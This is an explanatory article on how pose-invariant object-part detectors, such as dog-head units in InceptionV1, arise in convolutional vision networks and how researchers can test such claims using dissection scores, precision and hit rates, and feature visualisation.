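# Pose-Invariant Object-Part Detectors in Vision Networks and How to Test Them

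## What a pose-invariant part detector is

A pose-invariant part detector is a unit in an image-recognition network that responds to one kind of object part, such as a dog's head or a wheel, whichever way the object faces the camera. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay written at OpenAI by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, describes one candidate, a dog-head unit. It argues that people can understand a neural network by examining its units and connections one at a time, roughly as biologists study cells.

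They offered two kinds of evidence for the dog-head unit. One was a feature visualisation, an image that an optimisation program adjusts step by step until the unit responds as strongly as possible. No real dog could have the geometry in the resulting image, but it gave a good idea of what activates the unit. The other was a set of dataset examples, which are real photographs that activate the unit. They mentioned rendering a 3D dog's head from different angles as a further test, but claimed that running several such tests takes a lot of effort for high-level units like this one, while arguments from the network's weights remain easy to make.

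### How a unit gets its response

An image enters the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer passes a small window of weights over the grid. At each position it multiplies every number under the window by the matching weight and adds up the products, plus a constant. A function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) then turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The outcome is the activation at that position:

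activation = max(0, constant + sum of weight × input under the window)

Applying one set of weights at every position produces a grid of activations called a channel. A layer has dozens or hundreds of channels, and each window in the next layer spans all of them. Strictly speaking, a neuron is one channel at one position. But because all positions in a channel share weights, researchers usually treat the channel as the unit and name it by layer and number, as in 4e:55.

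The receptive field of a unit is the region of the image that can affect one of its activations. It grows with depth, because each activation is computed from a window of activations in the layer below, which have windows of their own. The region that matters in practice is much smaller than the architecture allows. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured it by covering each image with an 11-pixel patch at about 5,000 different positions and recording how much the unit's activation changed. In the last convolutional stage of their ImageNet network, the theoretical field was 195 pixels wide and the measured field was about 70.

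### The layers of InceptionV1

Most of the work on the dog-head unit and its neighbours used InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced this network, built for that year's ImageNet competition, in which a network assigns photographs to 1,000 classes. Around a hundred of those classes are dog breeds, which largely explains why the network has so many dog units.

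The first three layers are ordinary convolutions. The next nine are "Inception modules", which run convolutions with 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 windows alongside a pooling branch and stack the outputs into one set of channels. A 1×1 convolution before each of the larger ones cuts the number of channels to save computation. Max-pooling steps between some layers keep only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, which halves the width and height of the grid.

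In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) produced optimised images for every channel from mixed3a to mixed5b. The paper's appendix describes what each layer tends to respond to. The table combines such descriptions with the grid sizes and channel counts from Szegedy and colleagues. Researchers often drop the prefix "mixed" and write 4b for mixed4b.

| Layer | Grid | Channels | Typical responses |
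|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112×112 | 64 | Edges at one angle, colour contrasts |
| conv2d1 | 56×56 | 64 | Edges, with some tolerance for exact position |
| conv2d2 | 56×56 | 192 | Lines, corners, very small curves |
| mixed3a | 28×28 | 256 | Early curves, small circles, textures |
| mixed3b | 28×28 | 480 | Full curves, object boundaries, fur, crude small heads |
| mixed4a | 14×14 | 512 | Complex patterns, dog eyes |
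| mixed4b | 14×14 | 512 | Billiard balls, trees, buildings, dog heads |
| mixed4c | 14×14 | 512 | Wheels, cars, dogs on leashes |
| mixed4d | 14×14 | 528 | Dog snouts, snake heads |
| mixed4e | 14×14 | 832 | Particular animals, turtle shells, some odd mixtures |
| mixed5a | 7×7 | 832 | Balls, brass instruments, traffic lights |
| mixed5b | 7×7 | 1,024 | Collages without a clear subject |

Part detectors appear mostly in the mixed4 layers. Adding up the window sizes along the widest path gives a theoretical receptive field of about 91 pixels in mixed3b and 235 in mixed4b, and the input image is 224 pixels wide. So from mixed4b onwards, some units can in principle respond to anything in the image. The progression is less orderly than it looks in the table, because texture units persist as late as mixed4e and the first rough head detectors appear before several of the simpler patterns have gone.

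### Why pose is hard

Convolution handles changes in position almost automatically. If a dog moves sixteen pixels to the left, its activation in a mixed4 layer moves about one cell to the left, because the same weights apply everywhere. Convolution has no similar built-in way to handle the dog turning its head. From the front, two eyes sit above a foreshortened snout. In profile, only one eye is visible, the snout sticks out to one side, and an ear covers what used to be cheek. Pixel by pixel, a dog in profile may well be closer to a fox in profile than to the same dog from the front.

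DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, called the general problem "object tangling". Each image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. All the views of one dog's head form a curved sheet in that space, and the sheets of different objects fold around one another so that no flat boundary separates them. A recognition system has to transform the space until a flat boundary can separate the sheets.

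Evidence from brains suggests that changes in pose are harder to tolerate than changes in size or position. *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons* reports that neurons in inferotemporal cortex, a region critical for recognising objects, became tolerant to size and position first in their response, and to rotation and viewpoint later. Deep networks showed a similar order. A unit that still responds when the dog's head is smaller or further to the left has therefore passed an easier test than one for pose invariance.

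### Invariance and equivariance

A response is invariant to a transformation if it stays the same when the input undergoes that transformation. A unit can be invariant to some transformations but not others, so any claim of invariance has to specify which. For example, *Curve Detectors*, an article in the same series as *Zoom In*, reports that the curve units in mixed3b are invariant to brightness, texture and colour, but that each fires less the further a curve turns from the unit's preferred orientation.

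Equivariance is the other orderly way to handle a transformation. The response changes, but in a way that corresponds to the change in the input. Writing *g* for the transformation, *x* for the image and *f* for the map from image to activations, the two conditions are:

invariance: f(g·x) = f(x)

equivariance: f(g·x) = g·f(x)

On the right-hand side of the second line, *g* acts on the activations, for instance by reordering them. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses ten curve detectors as an example. When the image is rotated, each unit's response changes, but the pattern of activity stays the same apart from shifting around the ten units. Such families of units fit the formal definition only approximately, because some lack a member.

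In the middle layers, rotated copies become rarer and mirrored pairs become more common. For example, one unit responds to dog snouts pointing left and another to snouts pointing right, and flipping the photograph horizontally swaps their activations. Neither unit is pose-invariant. Together they encode which way the dog faces, information that an invariant unit discards. Someone who tested the left-facing unit only on left-facing dogs could easily mistake it for a general dog-snout detector.

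### Multifaceted and polysemantic units

An invariant head detector and a unit with no coherent subject both respond to pictures that look quite different from one another, so the two need different names.

A multifaceted unit responds to several different-looking cases of one thing. Unit 5a:9, for example, responds to balls that differ a good deal in colour and surface. A dog-head unit that responds to frontal and profile views would also be multifaceted. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. The standard example is 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its optimised images show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate items, so Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that cats and cars share some subtle property.

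The border between the two is not always clear. *Feature Visualization* mentions a reaction in mixed4e to both satellite dishes and sombreros. A shared shape probably explains this reaction, so it is a response to "one thing" if the label names a kind of outline, but not if it names a kind of object.

### Directions, superposition and circuits

Researchers study combinations of units as well as single units, partly because some units are polysemantic. They use "feature" to mean a property of the image that the network represents. A feature may correspond to a direction, which is a weighted combination of the units in a layer. Its strength is the sum of the units' activations, each multiplied by its weight. A single unit is a direction in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. In a simple example from *Feature Visualization*, adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit produced a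 black-and-white mosaic. Random directions often looked interpretable too, but less often than single units did.

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has units by spreading features over shared units. For example, Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector in mixed4c. The next layer spreads its signal over several units that mainly respond to dogs. Sparse autoencoders are models that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. They can undo some of this mixing, and Gorton (2024) showed this for the early layers in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*.

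A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. The invariant dog-head unit belongs to a circuit in which it receives input from separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads.

### The dispute of 2020

When *Zoom In* appeared, researchers disagreed about whether deep units like this one are meaningful, and many who thought they were saw little need to argue for it. In a 2015 review, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had written that intermediate layers recognise "parts of familiar objects" and that later layers combine those parts into objects.

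Some of the better evidence for that view comes from Zhou and colleagues, who trained a network to classify scenes, such as bedrooms and bookstores, without object labels. They then showed paid annotators the 60 image regions that most strongly activated each unit, and asked them to name the common theme and mark the images that did not fit. In each layer, about 60% of units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of the images. Many of the deeper units responded to whole objects, and a network of the same design trained on ImageNet had more units that responded to object parts. This is decent evidence that coherent units exist, but it covers only the strongest activations, and the researchers did not vary the viewpoint.

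In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) filtered the frequencies of small images in ways that left the objects recognisable to people. Networks trained on one version showed accuracy gaps of up to 28% across the versions, and more than doubling the depth barely helped. They concluded that the networks learn surface statistics rather than abstract concepts.

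In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a network that scores patches of 33×33 pixels separately and averages the scores, so the arrangement of the patches has no effect. The correct class was still among its top five predictions 87.6% of the time. In their example, five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

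The best-known experiment, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), tested InceptionV1 and people on images that had the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, InceptionV1's matched the shape 31.2% of the time and the texture 68.8%, while people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time.

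Other critics accepted that selective units exist but questioned whether they matter. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored each unit's selectivity by taking the difference between its mean activity for the class that activates it most and its mean activity for all other classes, then dividing by the sum of the two means. They then held units' activity at zero and measured how much the network's performance fell. Removing highly selective units hurt performance no more than removing unselective ones, and in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, selectivity and importance were negatively correlated (−0.428). Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, cited networks trained with a penalty on class selectivity, which showed that networks do not need it, and suggested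 that studying it in single neurons may be a "red herring".

Most of this evidence does not show whether a given unit detects dog heads. The patch and texture experiments measure a network's final answer, which could depend on fur even if the network contained an excellent dog-head unit. Morcos and colleagues measured class selectivity, which is different from part selectivity, and noted that they had not examined the selectivity of units for features. A perfect eye detector that responded equally to 400 animal classes out of 1,000, and to nothing else, would score only about 0.43 on their scale of 0 to 1.

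Still, the sceptical worry does apply to individual units. The optimised image for 4a:143 looks like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. But *Feature Visualization* shows several deliberately different optimised images for the same unit, some without eyes, and the photographs that activated it included a spoon with a colour and texture rather like dog fur, so the unit mostly tracks fur. Olah and colleagues conceded that people lacked clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object", which may be why the two camps so often misunderstood each other. Olah argued in a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, that at least one dog unit, 4b:409, requires snout, eyes and fur to appear in the right overall arrangement, which would make "fur detector" the wrong description of that unit.

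Later work has weakened the claim about texture more than the claim about arrangement. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, pointed out that the "texture" in the earlier hybrid images included pieces of contour and covered the background as well as the object. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. A standard ResNet50, a common network from 2015, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture and 83% when they cut images into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6×6 grid. With the 6×6 grid, people kept 76% and a ResNet50 trained with modern methods kept 62%.

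On a 224-pixel image, those grids give pieces about 75 and 37 pixels wide. In many photographs, a larger piece can hold a whole dog's head, while the smaller pieces usually cut through it. The numbers are consistent with a network that depends on intact parts and is fairly insensitive to where they sit. However, shuffling also creates false edges along every cut, and the finer grid creates more of them.

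## Choosing a unit and stating what is claimed about it

The mixed4 layers of InceptionV1, where most of its part detectors appear, have 2,896 channels in total. Testing every channel thoroughly would take too long, so the first step is a quick search for candidates.

One way to find a candidate unit is to browse Microscope, a tool in which OpenAI put optimised images and strongly activating photographs for each channel online. A likely dog-head unit is easy to spot there. Another way is to score every channel against photographs with the dog heads outlined, and look first at the channels with the highest scores. Browsing can turn up parts that nobody thought to outline, but scoring covers a whole layer in one pass and gives a number for each channel.

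With either method, the best of 2,896 channels will look good partly by luck. To avoid this, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) advises testing a label on different images from the ones that suggested it.

### Four claims that can fail

Calling a unit a "dog-head detector" makes several claims about it, and some can be true without the others. For InceptionV1's curve units, for example, it is fairly easy to show that the image contains a curve whenever one of them fires strongly. "Curve Detectors" (2020) separates that claim from four more contentious ones, which it calls causality, generality, purity and family. The table adapts each one to a dog's head.

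| Claim | Curve unit | Dog-head unit | What would refute it for the dog-head unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality | The curve causes the response, not something that tends to accompany curves | The head causes the response, not fur, a collar or a lawn | Covering the head barely lowers the activation |
| Generality | Curves of many sizes, colours and textures activate it | Heads of many breeds activate it from every side within a stated range | The response collapses for right-facing profiles |
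| Purity | It has no meaningful second function | Cat heads, dog paws and unrelated objects leave it quiet | A second kind of image accounts for a sizeable share of its activation |
| Family | The units together cover all orientations | Separate units cover the single poses, and this unit is not one of them | Mirroring the photographs silences it and activates a partner |

Generality needs the most care, because "from every side" is too vague to test. A usable version might be "for heads turned up to 90° to the left or right of the camera, the mean activation stays above half its value at the best angle." Both numbers are arbitrary, but if the tester writes them down beforehand, the unit can fail the test. The tester also has to decide whether to include the back of the head, which has ears and fur but no eyes or snout. A unit that does not respond to the back of the head may still deserve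 the name "dog-head detector", but it does not detect dog heads from every side.

Purity depends on how broad the label is. If the unit also responds to wolves, "dog head" is too narrow, but "canine head" may still fit. Researchers can change the label this way as long as they test the new one on new images.

The claim about a unit's family changes most between curve detectors and head detectors. Units that detect the same curve at other orientations help show what a curve detector does. A pose-invariant unit should have no such rotated counterparts, only the single-pose detectors that feed into it.

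### Seven lines of evidence

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the curve units really detect curves, and pointed out that none of the seven methods applies only to curves. For a pose-invariant dog-head unit, they would look like this:

1. **Feature visualisation.** Images optimised to activate the unit show dog heads.
2. **Dataset examples.** The photographs that activate it strongly contain dog heads, and those that activate it moderately contain less clear ones.
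3. **Synthetic examples.** Rendered dog heads activate it at every angle in the stated range, and rendered heads of other animals do not.
4. **Joint tuning.** As a head turns, the single-pose units take over from one another while this unit stays active.
5. **Feature implementation (rests on circuits).** The weights into the unit combine detectors for the head in its different poses.
6. **Feature use (rests on circuits).** The later units that take input from it respond to things that have dog heads.
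7. **Hand-written circuits (rests on circuits).** Someone who sets the weights by hand, following the supposed algorithm, gets a unit that behaves much like the original.

Some of these, such as joint tuning, become laborious for high-level units. To test a curve unit, one can rotate a photograph in the image plane with a line of code. But rotating the image doesn't turn a photographed dog's head towards the camera, so testing a dog-head unit requires either more photographs of the same dog or a 3D model.

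Olah and colleagues considered the first two lines alone "quite a strong argument". They are good evidence on causality and a partial check on purity. They are much weaker evidence on generality, because the dog heads in a unit's top photographs could all be facing the camera. Even all seven lines do not rule out a second kind of image that activates the unit rarely or weakly, as the researchers conceded for curves.

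### Scoring a unit against outlined parts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the comparison between units and labelled parts. They merged several datasets into one called Broden, which has pixel-level outlines for 234 kinds of part as well as labels for objects, materials, textures and so on.

Their procedure treats each unit as if its job were to colour in one concept. It starts by running every image through the network and collecting the unit's activations at all positions. The threshold for that unit is the value that only 0.5% of these activations exceed. The next step enlarges each activation map to the size of the image, filling in the gaps between grid points by interpolation, and marks every pixel that reaches the threshold. Writing *M* for the marked pixels and *L* for the pixels inside the outlined part, the score is the intersection over union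 (IoU):

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The sums include every image with at least one label of the same category. A dog's head is in the part category, so its sums include every image with at least one outlined part. If a unit marks 2,000 pixels, the heads cover 3,000, and 1,000 pixels are in both, the IoU is 1,000 / 4,000 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its IoU exceeded 0.04, and kept only its best-scoring label.

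That cut-off looks very low, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises it as unexplained. It adds that only a small fraction of units pass even in the best-scoring network, and that overlap does not show whether a unit plays any part in the network's predictions. Scores are low partly because the marked pixels can cover a much smaller area than the concept. If they make up 0.5% of all pixels and dog heads make up 5%, a unit scores only 0.1 even when every marked pixel lies inside a head. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This is a reasonable defence for comparing networks, which was their aim, but it does not help much with a single unit.

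For a single unit, a comparison with chance is more useful. *AtomEx* (2026) is a good example, although it studied groups of pixels in a vision transformer (a different design from a convolutional network) rather than units. *AtomEx* compared the groups with part outlines, then repeated the comparison after shifting the outlines at random, and again with groups from a different image of the same class. The last control matters for heads because they tend to appear in the same region of dog photographs, so a unit that always marked that region would overlap with many of them. The outlines came from PartImageNet++, which covers ImageNet photographs and includes the heads, bodies, tails and paws of beagles.

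None of this tests pose, because Broden has no viewpoint labels and merges labels such as "left front leg" into "leg". A unit that marked every left-facing head perfectly and missed an equal area of right-facing heads would still score 0.5, which is very high for this method. Someone testing for invariance needs to sort the labelled images by pose and compute a separate score for each group.

Keeping only a unit's best label can also hide its responses to other concepts. In a GoogLeNet trained to recognise scenes, one unit in layer 4e responded to both horses and dogs, and another to both white ellipsoids and jets.

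Bau and colleagues used the same scores to test whether single units are a good place to look for detectors. They replaced the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a network from 2012, with 256 random combinations of those units that carried the same information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. A search for part detectors should therefore start with single units, even though some features will turn out to be combinations of units.

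### How many parts have a detector

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, started from the parts instead. They took 105 parts of 16 kinds of object from PASCAL-Part, a dataset of images with object parts outlined, and asked how many of those parts had a detector in AlexNet.

The researchers counted each peak in a unit's activation map as a detection, with the unit's receptive field at that location as its bounding box. Since the receptive field is usually much larger than the part, they trained a small regression model for each unit-part pair to move and resize the box. A detection was correct if the adjusted box had an IoU of at least 0.4 with the true one. They scored each unit by average precision, which is high when a unit finds most examples of the part with few false positives. They also used a genetic algorithm,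 which repeatedly combines good groups of units to form better ones, to search for the group that worked best together.

A part counted as having emerged if the best combination in layer 5 detected it with an average precision above 30%. By this criterion, 34 of the 105 parts emerged. These were mostly large parts, such as torsos, or parts that help a lot in recognising the object, such as wheels and heads. Average precision was low for eyes, tails and headlights. The table gives some of the layer 5 results.

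| Part | Best single unit (%) | Best combination (%) | Units in the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's head | 58.2 | 58.2 | 1 |
| Cat's head | 53.9 | 59.1 | 10 |
| Cow's head | 24.6 | 41.7 | 34 |
| Horse's head | 16.1 | 27.7 | 22 |
| Cat's eye | 4.3 | 5.6 | 4 |
| Horse's torso | 65.2 | 72.3 | 29 |
| Mean of all 105 parts | 19.0 | 24.2 | 18.8 |

Pooling the units with the best individual scores gave a mean of 18.8%, no better than one unit, because the top units tended to capture the same aspect of the part. The genetic algorithm did better by choosing units that complemented each other. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues concluded that different units had learned different appearances of a part. Pose is probably one of the differences, and the cow's head, with its 34 units, seems to lack a single pose-invariant detector. But the team did not sort the images by viewpoint, so breed, size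 or lighting could account for some of the gain.

The test was lenient in several ways. The network had been trained on the same images, its input was limited to the inside of each object's bounding box, and the regression step raised the mean for single units from 6.1% to 19.0%. But the criterion heavily penalized responses to anything other than the part. When a combination only had to find more than half of the examples, 71 parts passed instead of 34. For dog heads, the combination found as many as 80%. Many of AlexNet's part detectors therefore respond to the part, but also to many other things.

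The choice of network made a moderate difference. The AlexNet in the table had extra training in locating objects. For combinations, a version trained only to classify ImageNet photographs averaged 23.2%, one trained on scenes averaged 18.1%, and the deeper VGG16, also trained to locate objects, averaged 26.1%.

In a second experiment, annotators looked at each unit's ten most activating images from each object class. They judged that, on average, 7% of units responded to a part of that object. Even so, 59 of the annotated parts had a detector, compared with 34 before. The researchers attributed the difference to the use of top-ten images, which show only a unit's strongest responses. One unit responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats, so an annotator who saw only the cars would have called it a wheel detector.

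They also partly answered the objection that overlap doesn't show what role a unit plays. When they set units to zero one at a time, only about nine of the 256 mattered much for recognising a given kind of object, and 40% of those were part detectors.

### Precision and hit rate

Top-ten images are flattering because they measure precision, the share of a unit's responses that are correct. They leave out the hit rate, the share of all the examples that the unit responds to. Suppose a unit fires on 100 images, 90 of which show a dog's head, in a set that contains 10,000 dog heads:

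precision = 90 / 100 = 0.9

hit rate = 90 / 10,000 = 0.009

The unit is nearly always right when it fires, but it misses more than 99% of dog heads. Its IoU, computed over images instead of pixels, is 90 / (100 + 10,000 − 90), or about 0.009, so the misses show up as a low score.

Gale and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found that one AlexNet unit, fc6.1199, had a precision of 0.98 for monarch butterflies but a hit rate of only 0.05, with 59 of the 1,241 monarchs passing the threshold. They compared several measures of selectivity and found that the most selective units had low hit rates, high rates of false alarms, or both. Units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that others had described as bus detectors also did poorly. Gale and colleagues concluded that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. The coherent themes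 that Zhou and colleagues found are also based on precision alone.

The butterfly unit's low hit rate is weaker evidence of a bad detector than it looks. A precision of 0.98 with 59 butterflies means that about 60 images passed the threshold, so even a perfect butterfly detector could not have had a hit rate above 60 / 1,241, which also rounds to 0.05. The threshold limits the dog-head unit's hit rate in the same way if "fires" means "is among its 100 strongest images". If "fires" means "has any activation at all", the dog-head unit is a bad detector. A hit rate is hard to interpret until the tester has tried lower thresholds.

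Gale and colleagues avoided this problem by using informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (the share of all other images that also pass). But when the part is rare, an impure unit can still have high informedness. For example, a unit that fires on 9,000 of 10,000 dog heads and on 10,000 of a million other images has an informedness of 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89, yet more than half of its responses are to something else.

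The case against object detectors does not directly apply to part detectors. A good wheel detector would fail as a bus detector, because it would fire on cars and miss buses whose wheels are hidden.

The curve researchers disagreed with the emphasis on hit rates for another reason. Weak activations are so common, and so hard to label, that they would dominate any such figure. They preferred to measure how much each kind of image contributes to a unit's average activation, which gives strong responses more weight. For unit 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves contributed 55% of that average. This is a fair way to judge what a unit mostly passes on to later layers, but it is less suitable for judging pose invariance. A unit that responds only to dog heads seen from the front could still get nearly all its activation from dog heads. It would miss heads in other poses, so a tester should check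 the misses for each pose separately.

Oikarinen and colleagues have since tested 18 such measures in two ways. They took a correct set of labels and either deleted half of them at random or added as many wrong labels as there were right ones. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five did so reliably: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (which combines precision and hit rate) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Judging by top images alone failed because the extra labels didn't change the score. In tests on units whose correct label was already known, correlation was best at identifying it. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the unit's activity as the truth and the label as the prediction, so their "recall" is what Gale and colleagues call precision, and their "precision" is the hit rate.

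### Automatic labels

Outlining parts by hand is slow, and a dataset may lack the part a tester needs. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, used a segmentation model that outlines whatever the user names in words. They divided each unit's activations into five ranges and found the best label for each. The labels had an average IoU of 0.212 with the segmentation model's outlines and 0.219 with human ones in the weakest range, and 0.079 and 0.070 in the strongest. A tester can now type "dog head" and get usable outlines, but "dog head in profile" is a harder request, and its outlines would need checking by eye.

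Their labels can join up to three concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT. This helps with purity, because a unit might fit "dog head OR cat head" better than either concept alone. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025), by the same researchers, finds the best possible combination for each unit. Where concepts overlap, the usual search had missed this combination in 10–40% of cases. Parts are especially prone to this error because they overlap with the objects they belong to, as a dog's head does with the dog.

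Other methods need no outlines. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed a label for a unit, and an image generator made five pictures to match the label, with varied camera angles and lighting. The language model then received the unit's average response to the pictures and proposed another label. This process ran for ten rounds. On a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, pictures of the final label activated the unit more than a random other image about 97% of the time, compared with 87% for the earlier method CLIP-Dissect.

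The 97% is an AUC, the area under a curve of hits against false alarms, but the correlation between the unit's activation and how well an image matched the label was only about 0.08. Some of the gap between the two figures may come from the model that judged the match. However, AUC is also one of the measures that failed the checks by Oikarinen and colleagues, who found that tests on generated pictures favour labels that are too narrow. This is a serious flaw for pose, since "dog head facing the camera" could score just as well for an invariant unit as for one that responds only to frontal heads. Keeping the responses to each camera angle separate, instead of averaging them, would at least give a rough first check of invariance.

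In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) addressed labels that describe something that only accompanies the feature. For example, a unit that responds to cartons can be labeled "cat" because cats like to sit in cartons. For each strongly activating image, they found the most similar image that activated the unit less than average, then asked a model what the strongly activating images had that the others lacked. This improved the labels.

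The same pairs would help test a candidate dog-head unit. If the similar but inactive images show dogs with their heads out of frame, "dog head" is a better label than "dog". If they show dogs in clear profile, the unit is not pose-invariant.

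## What visualisations and real images show

Feature visualisations and dataset examples are quick to produce, because they need only the network and a collection of photographs. Researchers can look at them first and then label the unit, whereas scores against labelled parts can only test a label that someone has already thought of.

### Building an image that activates the unit

The method in *Feature Visualization* starts from random noise. At each step, a program calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the unit's activation, then moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. The tester first has to choose exactly what to raise. For channel *z*, with *p* for a position on its grid, the two main options are:

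neuron objective: activation of *z* at one position *p*

channel objective: sum of the activations of *z* over all positions *p*

Most of the article's images used the channel objective, which tends to fill the picture with copies of the same pattern because every position adds to the total. With the neuron objective, anything that raises the activation has to fit inside one receptive field.

Without further constraints, optimising an image for a unit mostly produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but doesn't look like anything recognisable. Researchers reduce this noise with constraints called regularisers. Some penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at every step, although this also weakens genuine edges. Others shift, rotate and resize the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small changes keep growing.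 Researchers can also search only among images that a generator trained on photographs can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell which features came from the unit and which from the generator.

The article relied mainly on random changes to the image. Over 2,560 steps, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5° and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. It also adjusted the strength of coarse and fine patterns rather than individual pixels, which seemed to give better pictures sooner. The rotations were small and stayed in the plane of the picture, so they don't favour one head pose over another.

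A single optimised image often shows only one of the things that activate a unit. To bring out the others, the program can optimise several images at once and add a "diversity term", which rewards them for being different. For each image, it builds a table *G* with one entry for every pair of channels, *i* and *j*, in a layer:

G[i, j] = Σ over p of (activation of i at p × activation of j at p)

diversity = − Σ over pairs of images of cosine(G of one image, G of the other)

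An entry in *G* is large when two channels are active in the same places. The cosine is 1 when two tables have the same proportions, so the term penalises images in which the same combinations of channels are active together. With this term, optimising images for unit 4a:97 produced four different curvy patterns.

The diversity term can miss changes in pose. Summing over positions discards the layout, so two images with the same parts in different places can get nearly the same table. The term rewards a turned head only if the turn changes which channels fire together. Such a change is likely in layers with separate units for left-facing and right-facing snouts, but not certain elsewhere. According to the article, the pressure to be different can also make unrelated details appear, such as eyes. An extra eye in an image for a suspected dog-head unit could therefore come from a second viewpoint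 or from the diversity term.

Some older methods used photographs to produce varied visualisations. One sorted the activations from the training images into clusters and optimised an image for the centre of each cluster. Another started the optimisation from different photographs instead of noise. Someone testing for pose could start from a frontal head and from each profile, and see whether each image becomes a clearer head in the same pose or turns towards the front.

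### Sampling photographs across the whole range

Optimised images and the photographs that activate a unit most show only the top of its activation range. A unit might respond most strongly to frontal dog heads, at half strength to dog heads in profile, and at a quarter strength to cushions. To find this out, the tester has to sample photographs at random from each part of the range, including the part where the unit doesn't fire.

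The study of the curve unit 3b:379 is a good example to follow. The unit fires in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. The study sampled images at many levels of activation, using pre-ReLU values. The highest values came from clear curves in the unit's preferred orientation, and weakly positive ones from curves that were too flat or slightly off-angle. Values near zero mostly came from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative ones from curves turned more than 45° away.

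The negative values before ReLU would be especially useful for a dog-head unit. If right-facing profiles give strongly negative values while left-facing ones give positive values, the unit is not pose-invariant. After ReLU, the right-facing heads would give zero, the same as an empty lawn.

One of the researchers then labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. He took a fixed number from each band of activation, each band 100 wide, and sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way. The labels separated fairly cleanly by activation. However, since equal numbers came from each band, strong activations were far more common in the sample than in real use. To correct for this, the researchers weighted each band by how often it occurs and by how strongly the unit fires in it:

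contribution of a label = Σ over bands of (activation × frequency of the band × share of the band with that label)

For example, 1,000 cases with an activation of 20 contribute 20,000, and so do 50 cases with an activation of 400. Dividing each label's total by the sum for all labels gives its share of the unit's expected activation. The researchers calculated the 55% for curves and imperfect curves this way.

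The researchers attributed much of the remaining 45%, which seems high for a pure curve detector, to labelling errors. To check what had driven the unit, they multiplied each activation in the layer below by its weight into 3b:379 and optimised an image to match the result. These images revealed faint curves in many photographs labelled "unrelated". The researchers' explanation is probably right, but the original labelling was blind, unlike the correction, so 55% is the safer figure. The same technique showed that the unit was responding to the curves in clocks, which made up many of the strongest examples.

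To adapt this study to a dog-head unit, the tester would crop each photograph to the region that the unit responds to, then label the crop's pose as well as its content without seeing the activation. The tester would also need to compare the mix of poses in each activation band with the mix in the whole dataset, because if most of the photographed dogs face the camera, frontal heads will dominate every band even if the unit is perfectly invariant to pose.

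### Why an invariant unit produces an impossible head

The dog-head image in *Zoom In* has impossible geometry because of the way a unit adds up its inputs. If left-facing and right-facing heads both raise the activation, an image that includes both can raise it further. The objective doesn't require the image to be a possible view of a solid object, so eyes and snouts from several views merge into one head.

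A merged head is good evidence that features from more than one view raise the activation. A unit that detects only left-facing heads should produce heads that all face left. This comparison is easier to interpret with the neuron objective, because the channel objective could produce a left-facing head in one corner and a right-facing one in another.

It doesn't follow that each view is enough to activate the unit. Suppose a left-facing view adds 100, a right-facing view adds 100 and the constant is −120:

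both views together: max(0, −120 + 100 + 100) = 80

one view alone: max(0, −120 + 100) = 0

The optimised image for this unit would show a convincing dog head facing both ways, but the unit would never respond to a dog seen from one side. Testing it on photographs would reveal this immediately. An optimised image with a jumble of eyes and snouts could also come from a unit that responds to the number of dog parts, regardless of how they fit together.

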